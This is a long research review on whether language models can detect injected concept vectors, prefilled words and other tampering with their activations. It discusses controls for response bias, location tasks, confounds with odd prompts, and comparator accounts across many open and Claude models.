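A good set of controls includes easy factual questions, to detect a severe loss of confidence, and questions with no clear answer, to detect a constant push toward "yes". Either type alone can miss the effect that the other detects.

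Lindsey's result on unrelated questions therefore makes a severe loss of confidence unlikely in Opus 4.1, but it is weaker evidence against a constant push towards "yes". Going from a false positive rate of at most 3% to a detection rate of 20% takes a shift of at least 2.1 in log-odds, which would hardly change the answer to a factual question that started at −12. His result with reversed concept vectors is stronger evidence against such a push. At strength 4, they triggered reports about as well as the originals. If the vectors worked by pointing partly towards "yes", reversing them should have pushed the model towards "no". Disturbance alone does not seem to be enough, since even the oversized random vectors triggered reports in only 9 of 100 trials. A direct comparison would need the log-odds, which Lindsey did not publish.

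### Small models in which the bias explains everything

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, made the comparison in log-odds on Mistral-Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters. Godet injected an "all caps" vector at the last token of the prompt and asked the model either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1+1=3. Without the injection, the model always answered no to the question about injected thoughts. As the injection grew stronger, the log-odds for the two questions rose along much the same curve, and changing the layer also affected both similarly. At a strength of about 6, the model answered yes to the question about injected thoughts and no to the one about 1+1=3, which would look like detection to anyone who saw only the answers.

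Godet found the same pattern in smaller Qwen and Llama models, but the published curves come from one vector and one control question. A reader repeated the test on Google's Gemma 2 models with vectors for single words and got mixed results. The curves separated clearly for "sandwich" but much less for "water", and clear separations were more common in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 9-billion-parameter one.

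In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more thoroughly. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, injected one of ten concepts there, and asked whether it had noticed. With the strongest injection at the lowest layer, detection accuracy seemed to reach 97.3%. But the log-odds of answering yes had risen by 3.19 on this question and by 3.22 on factual questions whose correct answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

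The 97.3% also depends on the scoring method, which counted any rise in the log-odds of yes above their level without an injection as a detection. That level was −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 brought the log-odds only to −0.77, and the model still leaned towards no. From layer 8 upwards, the average shift was slightly negative for both questions, so an injection can also bias a model towards no.

### Fourteen models and an average near zero

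Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, extended the comparison to 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The post defines an introspection score as the shift in log-odds on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions whose answer is no. The average score was +0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.138 to +0.163). Sridharan takes this as evidence that injections mostly blur the model's preferences and that the apparent detection is a by-product.

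The scores behind the average vary widely, as Sridharan acknowledges. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored +4.14 and a Llama model with 3 billion scored +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and a Qwen model with 32 billion scored −2.83. The confidence interval is far too narrow to reflect this variation between models. Even if the other ten had scored zero, these four scores would give an interval of about ±1.1 for the average across models.

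The score has a further problem if Sridharan's explanation is right. Across questions, the starting log-odds best predicted the shift, with strong preferences moving furthest towards zero. Suppose an injection halves all log-odds and the model also detects it, which adds 3 to the log-odds of the detection question. That question goes from −5 to +0.5, a shift of 5.5. A factual question goes from −12 to −6, a shift of 6. The score is −0.5, although the model detected the injection. Subtracting shifts is fair only when the two questions start from about the same log-odds.

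Sridharan also reversed the questions, asking "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and, as a factual control, whether the Earth is round. A constant push towards yes should raise both. Detection should push the first towards no, and further than the second. The results varied:

- Qwen-235B moved towards no on both questions, which fits a loss of confidence.
- Mistral-123B moved towards no on the detection question and towards yes on the factual ones, as a model that detected the injection might.
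- Qwen-14B became more likely to say that an injection trial was a control trial.

Sridharan suspects that the reversed question confused some models. These figures are also averages over every layer and injection strength, which could hide an effect confined to a few layers, like the one Lindsey found in Claude.

In another test, Sridharan named one concept in the question and injected a very different one. When asked about "oceans", the models shifted towards yes about as much under the vector for "masquerades" as under the vector for "oceans", and no model showed a significant difference between the two. This is evidence against the models recognising the concept. But a comparator that passed on only the size of its error would produce the same result, so this test cannot distinguish such a comparator from a response bias.

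In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald found a different pattern in two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where the models denied an injection, the odds of yes in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without the injection, a rise of 2.3 to 6.9 in log-odds. On simple factual questions whose answer was no, the injection lowered the odds of yes, so a bias common to all questions cannot explain both results. At many layers, however, they found a bias towards yes on questions worded like the injection prompt, including questions about other models and absurd claims.

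The set-up evidently matters a lot, since *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no detections in 400 trials on one of the same models. A commenter on that post notes that Sridharan's sample contains no Anthropic model, so it cannot settle what happens in Claude.

### Turning the injection off before asking

In Godet and Sridharan's experiments, the vector is still acting on the network when the model chooses its answer. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, avoided this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by injecting a concept while the model processed a first message and a prefilled reply, then removing the vector before asking about it. The model could still reach the altered activations through attention, but the vector no longer acted directly on its answer.

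Vogel concluded that the effect was specific to the question about injections, because the chance of a yes to factual questions barely changed. In log-odds, the difference is smaller than it appears in percentages. The table gives the results for the vector "cat", with Vogel's percentages converted in the last column.

| Question and added text | Yes without injection | Yes with injection | Shift in log-odds |
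|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought, no added text | 0.150% | 0.522% | +1.3 |
| Injected thought, document on AI introspection | 0.757% | 53.1% | +5.0 |
| Same document, but the prompt gives the wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | +2.1 |
| Injected thought, meaningless filler of the same length | 0.020% | 4.2% | +5.4 |
| Factual questions, document on AI introspection | 0.001% | 0.005% | about +1.6 |

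With the document, the question about injected thoughts shifted about three times as far as the factual questions, so an equal shift across all questions does not explain the result. Without the document, it shifted no further than the factual questions did with the document. The injection moved the log-odds at least as far with filler text as with the document, but the document raised the starting point, so the same injection was enough to produce a yes. This changes how to read the drop from 53.1% to 4.2% with filler text, which Vogel took as a sign that the document's content mattered and not only its length.

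Sridharan objected that Vogel's paper covered only one model and compared probabilities. After reading Sridharan's post, Vogel replied that leaving the vector on probably caused most of the noise in the answers. Leaving it on also makes naming the concept uninformative, since an active vector favours the concept word anyway. Both have a point, and the later study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues partly settles the dispute, because its 34 control questions start from different log-odds.

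With the document, the share of yes answers about injections rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds. A constant push of that size would move an evenly balanced question, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, from 50% to 99% yes, but questions of this kind moved by at most 8 percentage points. A loss of confidence large enough to explain the 39.9% would move a factual question from log-odds of −12 to about −1, or 27% yes, but the easy factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. No mixture of a constant push and a uniform loss of confidence fits all three figures. The conversion to log-odds is rough because the percentages are averages over nine concepts and several questions, but the discrepancies are large.

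Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the share of yes answers by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. However, the share shifted by up to 25.8 points on four questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several prompts, it shifted more on these than on the question about injections. An injection may therefore have a special effect on answers to questions that confuse the model, which could well include a question about its own activations.

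### Asking where or how strongly

Vogel's reply to Godet's earlier objection led Godet to drop yes-or-no answers. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet shows the model five numbered sentences, injects a concept into one of them, and prefills the answer up to the number. A push towards yes cannot help, because the prefilled text already contains the yes. Godet tests each set of sentences five times, injecting the concept into a different sentence each time, so a preference for one number cannot help either. Models began to beat the 20% chance rate at about a billion parameters, and larger ones did better. Gemma-3-27B reached 98% with an injection at layer 18, though from only 50 predictions.

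Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which bias accounted for all the apparent detection, which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against a chance level of 10%. The researchers also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, swapping the strengths to cancel any preference for one position. Accuracy reached 83% for strengths of 3 and 7, against a chance level of 50%. Both abilities appeared only when the injection was in the lowest layers, and fell to chance or below in the upper half of the network. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* also uses location tasks to avoid the bias toward saying yes.

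So a model whose yes answers are worthless can still have information about the injection. Godet goes further and argues that high accuracy on the location task must mean introspection because it can't be faked, but this seems too strong. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, it chose the altered one no more often than chance, which rules out a fixed tendency to name that sentence. But when a reader asked Qwen 2.5 14B and other models which sentence was the most *abstract*, they picked the altered one at least as often as when asked about injected thoughts. Many of the vectors ran from a specific word to a general one, such as "dog" to "animal". The injection may have made the sentence read as more abstract, and the model may simply have picked the sentence that seemed different.

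### When a correct report bypasses the state

Response bias is one case of a more general problem, which Morris and Plunkett describe in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). To show that a report depends on an internal state, an experimenter changes the state and checks whether the report changes with it. In causal bypassing, the intervention produces the correct report without acting through the state. For example, suppose a model is trained on examples of risky choices and then describes itself as fond of risk. It may be reporting the tendency, or the examples may have taught it the tendency and the description separately.

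Morris and Plunkett argue that detecting an injection is less vulnerable to this problem than identifying the concept. Their reasoning is close to Lindsey's. A vector for "dust" can directly make the model say "dust", but they saw no plausible way for the vector to make the model report an injection except through the state it creates.

A commenter named Derek then suggested that the injection could make the model say yes by giving it an impulse to talk about the injected concept. He compared the steering vector to a bet that pays a playwright $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" into a play. In a scene where a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything, the playwright has the patient say yes so that the patient can mention an aardvark. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post conceding that detection might not avoid the problem.

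Lindsey responded to this objection with a prompt that let the model talk about any concept, and the small drop to 18% counts against the objection. A stricter test proposed in the discussion is to ask about a concept other than the injected one, so that a tendency to mention the injected concept would favour a no. Sridharan's test with "oceans" and "masquerades" comes close to this. The models still moved towards yes, and they could answer with only one word, so a tendency to bring up masquerades is an unlikely cause. A general bias towards yes could still be the cause, and it would also bypass the state.

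### What each design removes and what it costs

| Design | Explanation it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare shifts in log-odds with control questions that start from the same log-odds | A bias that depends only on how sure the model was | Requires token probabilities and a search for matching questions |
| Reverse the question, so that "no" reports an injection | A push towards yes | A loss of confidence still looks like detection, and models may misread the question |
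| Inject random vectors of the same length | An effect of any disturbance, whatever its direction | Leaves open a push peculiar to concept vectors |
| Remove the vector before asking | Direct interference with the answer | Tests access to earlier activity, and the effect may be weak without a helpful prompt |
| Ask for the position or the stronger of two injections | Any bias towards yes or no | Tells the model that there was an injection, so it cannot measure detection or false positives |

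The first design is the better starting point when token probabilities are available, because it tests the yes-or-no report itself. A location task works better as a supplement, because it can show that information about the injection reaches the answer, but a model could do well on it without ever reporting an injection unprompted.

A comparator could pass every one of these tests. Its error signal would affect only answers about unusual activity, so answers to factual questions would not change. It could find the altered sentence just by picking the position with the largest error, and identify the stronger injection just by comparing the sizes of two errors. The stronger injection should then be easier to identify when the gap in strength is larger, and Hahami and colleagues found higher accuracy for strengths of 3 and 7 than for 3 and 5.

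## Ask the model to tell a tampered state from one that is merely unusual

A comparator can pass the tests for response bias because the only unusual trials or sentences in those tests are the injected ones. "Someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are both true on an injected trial and both false on a normal one, so correct answers do not show which of the two a model can judge. Singh and colleagues identified this confound, which an experiment can remove only by including trials on which just one of the statements is true.

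| Trial | Has someone changed the activations? | Is the state unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No |
| Injection of a concept that does not fit the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt that pushes the model towards a concept | No | Yes |
| Injection of a concept that fits the conversation | Yes | Much less so |

Lindsey's experiment and most of its successors use only the first two kinds of trial. Singh and colleagues added the prompt that pushes the model towards a concept.

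### Pushing the model through its prompt

The researchers call the new condition "gaslighting". The prompt contains statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi", but the researchers don't alter the activations. They wrote the statements by filling 18 templates with 32 concepts, ranging from apples and Zurich to malice and vagueness. On other trials, they injected vectors for the same concepts.

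They then asked the model about the trial in two ways. In the two-option version, they told the model that the researcher would either inject a thought or do nothing, so it had no way to report an odd prompt. In the three-option version, they told it that the researcher would inject a thought on a third of the trials, manipulate the prompt on another third to make the model talk about a certain word, and do nothing on the rest. The model had to begin its reply with the number of its answer and, if it answered that the researcher had done something, name the concept. Singh and colleagues shuffled the options because models are often sensitive to their order. They also worded each version both as a plain instruction and as a conversation.

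The experiment used four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B. The injection covered the line "Trial 1: What do you detect?" at the end of the prompt. In Gemma it also continued through the reply, because injecting into the prompt alone did not change Gemma's replies to neutral prompts. In the other models, continuing the injection made the output unintelligible. Singh and colleagues searched a range of layers and strengths and reported the settings at which each model detected injections well, so the test favoured the models.

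### What the models answered

With two options, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma behaved much like Claude in Lindsey's experiment. They made very few false reports on normal trials and detected some of the injections. But they also reported an injection on many trials where only the prompt was odd. The paper's appendix gives these percentages for Gemma:

| What the researchers did | Gemma answered "nothing" | Gemma answered "injection" | Unusable answer |
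|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Injected a concept | 86.9% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Pushed it towards a concept through the prompt | 51.5% | 48.5% | 0.0% |

With equal numbers of all three kinds of trial, only about 18% of Gemma's reports would be right, because 10.9 of every 59.4 would come from injected trials. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the reports are always right.

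Gemma detected an average of 10.9% of injections in these trials, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points across concepts, so it probably missed most concepts almost every time and caught a few of them often. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma did not clearly reproduce the effect they found in Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen did not reproduce it at all. In the appendix results, it reported none of the injections and 3.8% of the odd prompts.

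The third option did not help. Llama-3.1-70B scored near chance and answered "injection" most of the time. Gemma mostly answered that the researcher had done nothing. Qwen attributed at most 7.7% of the manipulated trials to an injection or the prompt, and told the two apart no better than the other models did. With both prompt wordings, wherever a model showed Lindsey's pattern with two options, it could not reliably tell injections from odd prompts when given three options.

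A score near chance can hide information that the model has. A model that answers "injection" on every trial and a model that answers "nothing" on every trial both score one third, however much either has registered about its state. Such habits are easy to shift. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding a trained steering vector improves detection by about 75%, and Singh and colleagues themselves read this as a sign that reports depend heavily on a criterion that post-training has shaped. Since the model's answer starts with a number, an experimenter could instead compare the log-odds

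ln(P("injection") / P("prompt manipulation"))

between injected trials and prompted ones. A general reluctance to report anything would lower both probabilities and could leave their ratio unchanged. If the log-odds were higher on injected trials, the model would have some information about the cause, even if it answered "nothing" every time.

### Knowing a state without knowing its cause

Singh and colleagues conclude that the original successes reflect a general ability to detect anomalies. Their results fit that conclusion, but the ability cannot be fully general, because a single out-of-place word in the prompt caused no false alarms in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment. Singh and colleagues go further and treat the ability to tell an injection from a prompt as a minimal requirement for second-order processing. This assumes that a system that represents its own state must also be able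 to tell what produced it.

People do not meet that requirement. Someone who feels dizzy can describe the dizziness accurately without knowing whether a new medicine or a missed meal is to blame, and patients have taken movements and desires that an electrode produced for their own. To work out a cause from a state, one also needs to know how often each cause produces that state. Suppose a model reads its own activity perfectly and finds that "sushi" is strongly active. If injections and prompts are equally common, and each produces such a state on 60% of its trials, then

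P(injection | state) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5

Even with perfect knowledge of its own state, a model could only guess at what caused it. Singh and colleagues come close to conceding this in a footnote. They say some prompts very probably produce hidden states similar to those under injection, so it is unclear whether any model could tell the two apart in general. If so, failing to tell them apart is poor evidence that a model lacks second-order processing.

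The model can also read the instruction to be obsessed with sushi in its prompt, so the failure is surprising on either account. Suppose a model detects injections no better than Gemma did in the table, and answers "prompt manipulation" whenever the prompt tells it to be obsessed with something. It would be right on every normal trial, every prompted trial and 10.9% of injected trials, which averages to 70%, more than twice the chance level. A model with only a comparator and the ability to read its prompt could reach that score.

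So the three-option test is less informative than it looks, whether a model passes or fails. A model could pass without monitoring itself, and Singh and colleagues agree that passing would not establish introspection. A model that fails has not used a plain sentence in its prompt to choose between two labels. It may have access to its state but fail to connect the sentence with the question.

The experiment does establish a narrower point. When these models say that someone injected a thought, the words do not reliably have their ordinary English meaning. They are closer to "something is pushing me towards a topic". This matters for anyone who hopes to use such reports to detect tampering, but it matters less to the dispute about mechanism. The two sides of that dispute are closer than their papers' titles suggest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes introspective awareness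 as "grounded in nontrivial internal anomaly detection". Singh and colleagues answer that this leaves open whether the underlying signal is a first-order reaction to an anomaly or a second-order representation of one.

### Matching the disturbance

Gemma reported 48.5% of odd prompts and 10.9% of injections. The prompts may have disturbed its activity more than the injections did. Or the disturbances may have been about equal. If so, Gemma gave both causes the same label but responded to them differently, which a bare comparator could not do. The researchers used the same concepts in both conditions, but they chose the injection strengths by how well the model detected them, so the percentages don't show which explanation is right.

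To match the conditions, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Record the activations over the line "Trial 1: What do you detect?" on many normal trials, at a layer above the injection, and compute their average and spread.
2. For every injected and prompted trial, compute the distance d from that average, along with the activity in the direction of the concept.
3. Pair each injected trial with a prompted trial for the same concept on which both numbers are nearly the same.
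4. Compare how often the model reports an injection within the pairs.

Estimating the spread takes more normal trials than there are axes. For vectors of 5,120 numbers, it is more practical to keep only the few hundred axes along which normal activity varies most, and to check separately that the injected vectors still show up along them. Matching at several layers is safer than matching at one, because a disturbance can grow or fade as it passes through later layers.

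Two states equally far from normal activity can produce different prediction errors. Suppose activity for "sushi" is normally 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and both an injection and an instruction raise it to 4. A fixed alarm receives the same signal in both cases. A comparator that accounts for the instruction might predict 3 after the instruction but still predict 0 after the injection, so its errors are 1 and 4, and the squared distances are 1 and 16. It should therefore report injections much more often. Gemma's results show the opposite, which counts against a comparator that uses the context well, unless the oddness of the instruction itself caused the error.

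To match the errors as well, the experimenter needs prompts that activate a concept unexpectedly, such as a passage on tax law that breaks off to mention sushi just before the question. The experimenter also has to estimate the expected activity, since nobody can read the comparator's prediction directly. One could train a simple model on ordinary text to predict the activations at one position from those at earlier positions, and use its error as a stand-in. This estimate may differ from what the network computes, so a small difference between the matched conditions would be weak evidence.

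Copying activations gives a closer match. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt about being obsessed with sushi, saves the activations over the trial line at one layer, and pastes them into a second run whose prompt has a harmless sentence of the same length in place of the sushi sentence. The two runs then have identical activations over the trial line at that layer. If the model reports an injection more often in the second run, the difference must come from the earlier part of the prompt, where only the first run contains a reason to think about sushi. A comparator could produce that difference, unlike a fixed alarm that responds only to the trial line.

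Studies from the autumn of 2026 reduce a related confound by asking where the injection was. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, for example, the model names one of ten positions or answers "none". Rubin and colleagues note that such tasks make it harder to succeed by noticing a general difference between disturbed and undisturbed inputs. But the altered position is still the only unusual one, so "which position did someone alter?" and "which position is strangest?" have the same answer. Adding a decoy would give the two questions different answers. One sentence would contain the injection, and another would have odd wording that disturbs the activations by the same amount. A comparator should pick the two about equally often.

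### Practice with feedback

During training, nobody injected concepts into these models and then told them what had happened. The models may be like someone who takes a drug for the first time and notices the effects but cannot tell that the drug is causing them. A few dozen practice trials with the right answers might teach a model which states go with which cause. These trials would have to stay in context with their injections in place, so that the model could still attend to the altered activations.

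The model may learn an easier task instead. In a study by Li Ji-An and co-workers, Llama models read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, with labels computed from the models' own activations. The models learned to predict the labels of new descriptions, which seemed to show that they could monitor those activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment after shuffling the ethical judgments used to train the classifier behind the labels. The labels still reflected the activations but no longer had an everyday meaning, and accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. The models had apparently learned to judge the actions rather than read their own activations.

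In a test of tampering, a model could easily learn to answer "prompt manipulation" whenever it sees an instruction about sushi. An experimenter can prevent this by putting such instructions in half of the injected trials and half of the others, and asking only whether anyone changed the activations. The text then gives no clue to the answer. If the prediction errors are also matched, a bare comparator can't distinguish the injected trials from the others, because it passes on only the error. Success would then mean that the model has other information about the cause.

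Changing the model's weights is a more powerful form of practice, but the results are harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect 95.5% of injections with no false positives. Singh's team avoided trained models in their own experiment because training may create a new mechanism for one task instead of drawing out a general ability. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, which trains small models to report disturbances, is open to the same doubt. Researchers should therefore test a trained model on a kind of interference that wasn't in its training, such as activations copied from another run. If the model has learned only to recognize steering vectors, its performance should drop sharply.

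### Separate questions for the state and the cause

Singh and colleagues' three-option prompt makes the model choose a cause and does not let it answer that it cannot tell. A better version would ask which concept is unusually active, then whether anything in the conversation called for it, and then what made it active, with "I don't know" as an option for the last question. A model that accurately described what it could observe of its state, but did not know the cause, would fail the three-option test.

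On injected trials, the experimenter should remove the vector before asking, as Vogel did, so that it does not supply the concept word directly. On prompted trials, naming the concept proves little because the word is already in the text. The main comparison is between answers to the second and third questions on trials where the model has named the concept.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues have partly done this with models that accept images. The models list what they see separately from any injected thought, so a reply might give a laptop as the object and an airplane as the thought. The researchers can therefore record when a model lists the injected concept as something visible. That mistake is especially useful because the concept has reached the model's answer, but the model has attributed it to the wrong source.

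The accounts make these predictions for the different versions of the test:

| Version | Fixed alarm | Comparator | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, with prompted trials | Reports prompts that push activity past a limit | Reports prompts in proportion to the error they cause | No firm prediction, since neither option describes an odd prompt |
| Three options | Cannot separate the causes without using the text | Same as the alarm | Can separate them by using the text, but need not know the cause from the state |
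| Equal activity, matched or copied | Reports both conditions equally often | Reports the concept more often when the prompt gives no reason for it | Recognises the concept in both and can say whether the prompt called for it |
| Equal prediction error | Reports whichever condition has more activity past a limit | Reports both equally often | Can answer differently if the state carries a trace of its cause |
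| Practice on trials with equal activity and error, and uninformative text | Stays at chance | Stays at chance | Improves if there is such a trace, and copes with new kinds of interference |
| Separate questions about state and cause | Says at most which limit was passed, and takes the cause from the prompt | Describes the error, and takes the cause from the prompt | Describes the state correctly, and may answer "I don't know" about the cause |

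## Change the prediction and see whether the report changes

If a comparator produces the model's report, the report should fade once the comparator expects the signal, as a delayed tap felt weaker after 500 delayed taps in Kilteni and colleagues' experiment. This should be easier to test with a language model than with a person, since an experimenter can write directly to the activations that would hold the prediction. So far, researchers seem to have changed the prediction this way only for words that someone else inserted into the model's response.

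### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked it to say immediately what word it thought about. He then prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that it was an accident.

He repeated the trial, this time adding the vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the reply. The text was the same, but the model now said more often that it had meant the word, and it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one printed example, the model confidently gives a plausible reason. In the example with "bread", it begins to explain itself, remarks on how odd the explanation is, and backs away from it.

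Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentence and word at different layers and at strengths from 1 to 16. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word, and the "apology rate" is the share of replies that did. A reply that first claimed the word and later retreated did not count. Replies were at most 20 tokens long, so the apology rate mostly measures the model's first reaction.

Three controls narrow down the explanation:

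- Lindsey injected a different, random concept into the sentence. If any disturbance made the model more agreeable, this would have reduced apologies just as much, but the matching concept reduced them further.
- He injected the matching concept after the prefill, on the line with the question. This had no similar effect, so the vector does not simply make "bread" seem reasonable while the model is answering.
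- He asked the model to repeat the sentence under the same injection, to check that the vector had not overwritten the sentence.

The effect appeared only in a certain range of layers and peaked just over halfway up the network. Injecting about two thirds of the way up, where Opus 4.1 was best at reporting injected thoughts, did not produce it. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Evidence of a comparator for prefilled words is therefore only indirect evidence of one for injected thoughts.

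Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. Lindsey measured the drop from the lower of two apology rates, the rate without an injection and the rate with a different concept injected. This is a strict comparison, but he also reported results at the best layer and strength for each model, which favours the models.

### How well the motor model fits

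| Part of the comparator | When someone reaches for a cup | In the prefill experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Signal to the muscles | Choice of the next word |
| Efference copy | Copy of that signal | Activity before the reply that reflects what the model was about to say |
| Prediction | How the reach should look and feel | The word the model was about to say |
| Outcome | How it does look and feel | The word in the model's turn |
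| Error | Difference between the two sensations | Mismatch between the two words, which the model calls an accident |

The forward model has almost nothing to translate in the right-hand column, because a language model's output word returns as input unchanged. For a reach, the forward model has to translate muscle signals into the sensations they should produce.

The efference copy fits least well, since it is a copy of a command the brain has sent. On a prefilled turn the model sends no command, because the experimenter supplies the word first. The injected vector changes only what the model was inclined to say. Language models also predict words they will not write, such as the next word in a user's message. Lindsey calls the predictions in the assistant's turn "intentions" because the software picks the model's words from them.

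The model also has to distinguish its own words from other text, and it can use the layout of the conversation to do so. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system message. The set-up was the same regardless of who had written the text. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations clearly distinguished the version in the assistant's turn from the others. For one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of answering that it had written the message was 0.77 when the message was in its own turn, and at most 0.07 otherwise. When the researchers replaced the activations along a few directions in each layer with their values from the user's version, the claims of authorship disappeared in all seven configurations tested.

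Li and colleagues compare this mark with corollary discharge, the signal that lets a cricket ignore its own chirps. But the cricket's signal comes from its command to chirp, while the model's mark comes from a header that anyone can type.

If the layout marks "bread" as the model's own word and the earlier activity did not lead up to it, "accident" is a natural description, as it is for a slip of the tongue. But Lindsey's question encourages that description, because its wording implies that the model said the word and does not offer the answer that someone else wrote it.

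### Remembering the word or working it out again

The model could also disown "bread" without storing a prediction, by rereading the sentence and working out that it was very unlikely to have answered "bread". Lindsey's result rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the model uses only the words of the sentence, because the injected vector changed the model's report while leaving those words readable.

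It does not rule out every version. Many layers lie between the words and a finished intention, and Lindsey acknowledges that the model could use any of them. An injection halfway up the network might make the model represent the sentence as partly about bread. If the model then recomputed its likely answer, "bread" would become more probable.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B answer a request and then judge whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. They paired open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, with specific requests of the same length, such as to describe haggis. After the model had answered, they overwrote its cached keys and values for the request, the stored results that later tokens read through attention, with those from the paired request.

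This changed the verdict in both directions:

- When the model had chosen a food freely, giving it the cache from the haggis request made it report a prefill that had not happened. The swap produced such errors for all eight topics at some point in the reply, and for five of them when it began with the first token.
- When the researchers had prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request, the haggis cache made the model accept the words as its own. Across five topics, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

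The swap worked even just before the verdict, when the answer and the activations on it were already fixed. A comparator would produce this result, since only the stored expectation had changed. But the cache holds the request as well as any plan for answering it. If the model reread the request after the swap, the request would be about haggis, and an answer about haggis would make sense. Lindsey's injection experiment handles this problem better because it includes a check that the model can still read the sentence. One could combine the two methods by swapping the cache only in the upper layers and asking the model to repeat the request.

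The late swap also shows that Llama makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict, whereas a motor comparator works during the movement. Llama also has a more automatic representation of how surprising each incoming word is, which affects how confident its next predictions are. When Asvin G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap's effect along the directions for surprise and confidence, the verdict did not change. The remaining part reproduced the swap's full effect on the verdict. A model can thus use one process to respond to a surprising word and another to judge where the word came from, much as people can correct errors in their hand movements that they cannot report.

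### Other signs of tampering

A model may also recognise a prefill by its style. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions each model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of insertions that opposed its preference and never disowned untampered text.

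If models compare a prefill with what they had planned to say, they should more readily detect text that argues against their preference. Of the four models that detected prefills above chance, three detected opposing text more readily, with odds 1.7 to 3.7 times higher than for text that agreed with them. Opposing text had a much larger effect on the final answer. The odds that the model's answer would depart from the inserted position were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher with opposing text, depending on the model.

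Changing the style had nearly the opposite effect. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their final answers changed little. A comparator could respond to style because an unfamiliar phrase is improbable given the model's own predictions, but an outsider who knew how the model usually writes could also spot the phrase. To test whether the model compares text with a stored intention, experimenters should therefore use prefills that the model wrote on another occasion, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did.

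Models often do not report a word that was unlikely by their own predictions. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model was writing. All 19 open models assigned lower average probability to the words after a swap than to words in a normal answer. Yet fewer than 0.1% of the judged replies mentioned a substitution. When models mentioned the odd word, they usually attributed it to a typo, the user's question or their own sense of humour; Gemma 3 27B, for example, said it had been "trying to be playful".

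Cetoli concludes that every model registers the swap internally. This may be too strong, since a stray "scarf" mid-sentence makes the rest harder for any reader to predict. The models also had no warning that anyone might change their words, whereas Lindsey's question suggested that something might have gone wrong.

### Attention heads that check for agreement

Lindsey suggests that the comparison may be done by a type of attention head that he and other Anthropic researchers had found in a Claude Haiku model. In a 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They found heads that test whether "banana" and "yellow" fit together, though they had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow".

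An attention head gives each earlier position a score that determines how much it reads from there. Leaving out scaling, the score is

s = xᵀWy

where x is the activation at the reading position, y is the activation at the earlier position, and W is a matrix that the head learned in training. In "concordance heads", "yellow" at x and "banana" at y raise the score, and "red" and "banana" lower it. "Discordance heads" do the reverse. The heads then pass on a signal for a plausible property or a false statement. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" at the reading position, the model's answer changed from yes to no, although the prompt still contained the word "yellow". The same heads also helped to check whether 18+5=23.

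In the prefill experiment, x would represent the word in the reply and y the word the model had intended. If the intended word was "clock", subtracting it from "bread" would leave a difference that depends on both words. A concordance head would compare the words without subtracting, and would pass on little more than how well they fit. A model that relied on such heads might therefore detect that "bread" was wrong without being able to identify the intended word. An experimenter could test this by asking for the intended word and comparing the answer with the most probable word before the prefill.

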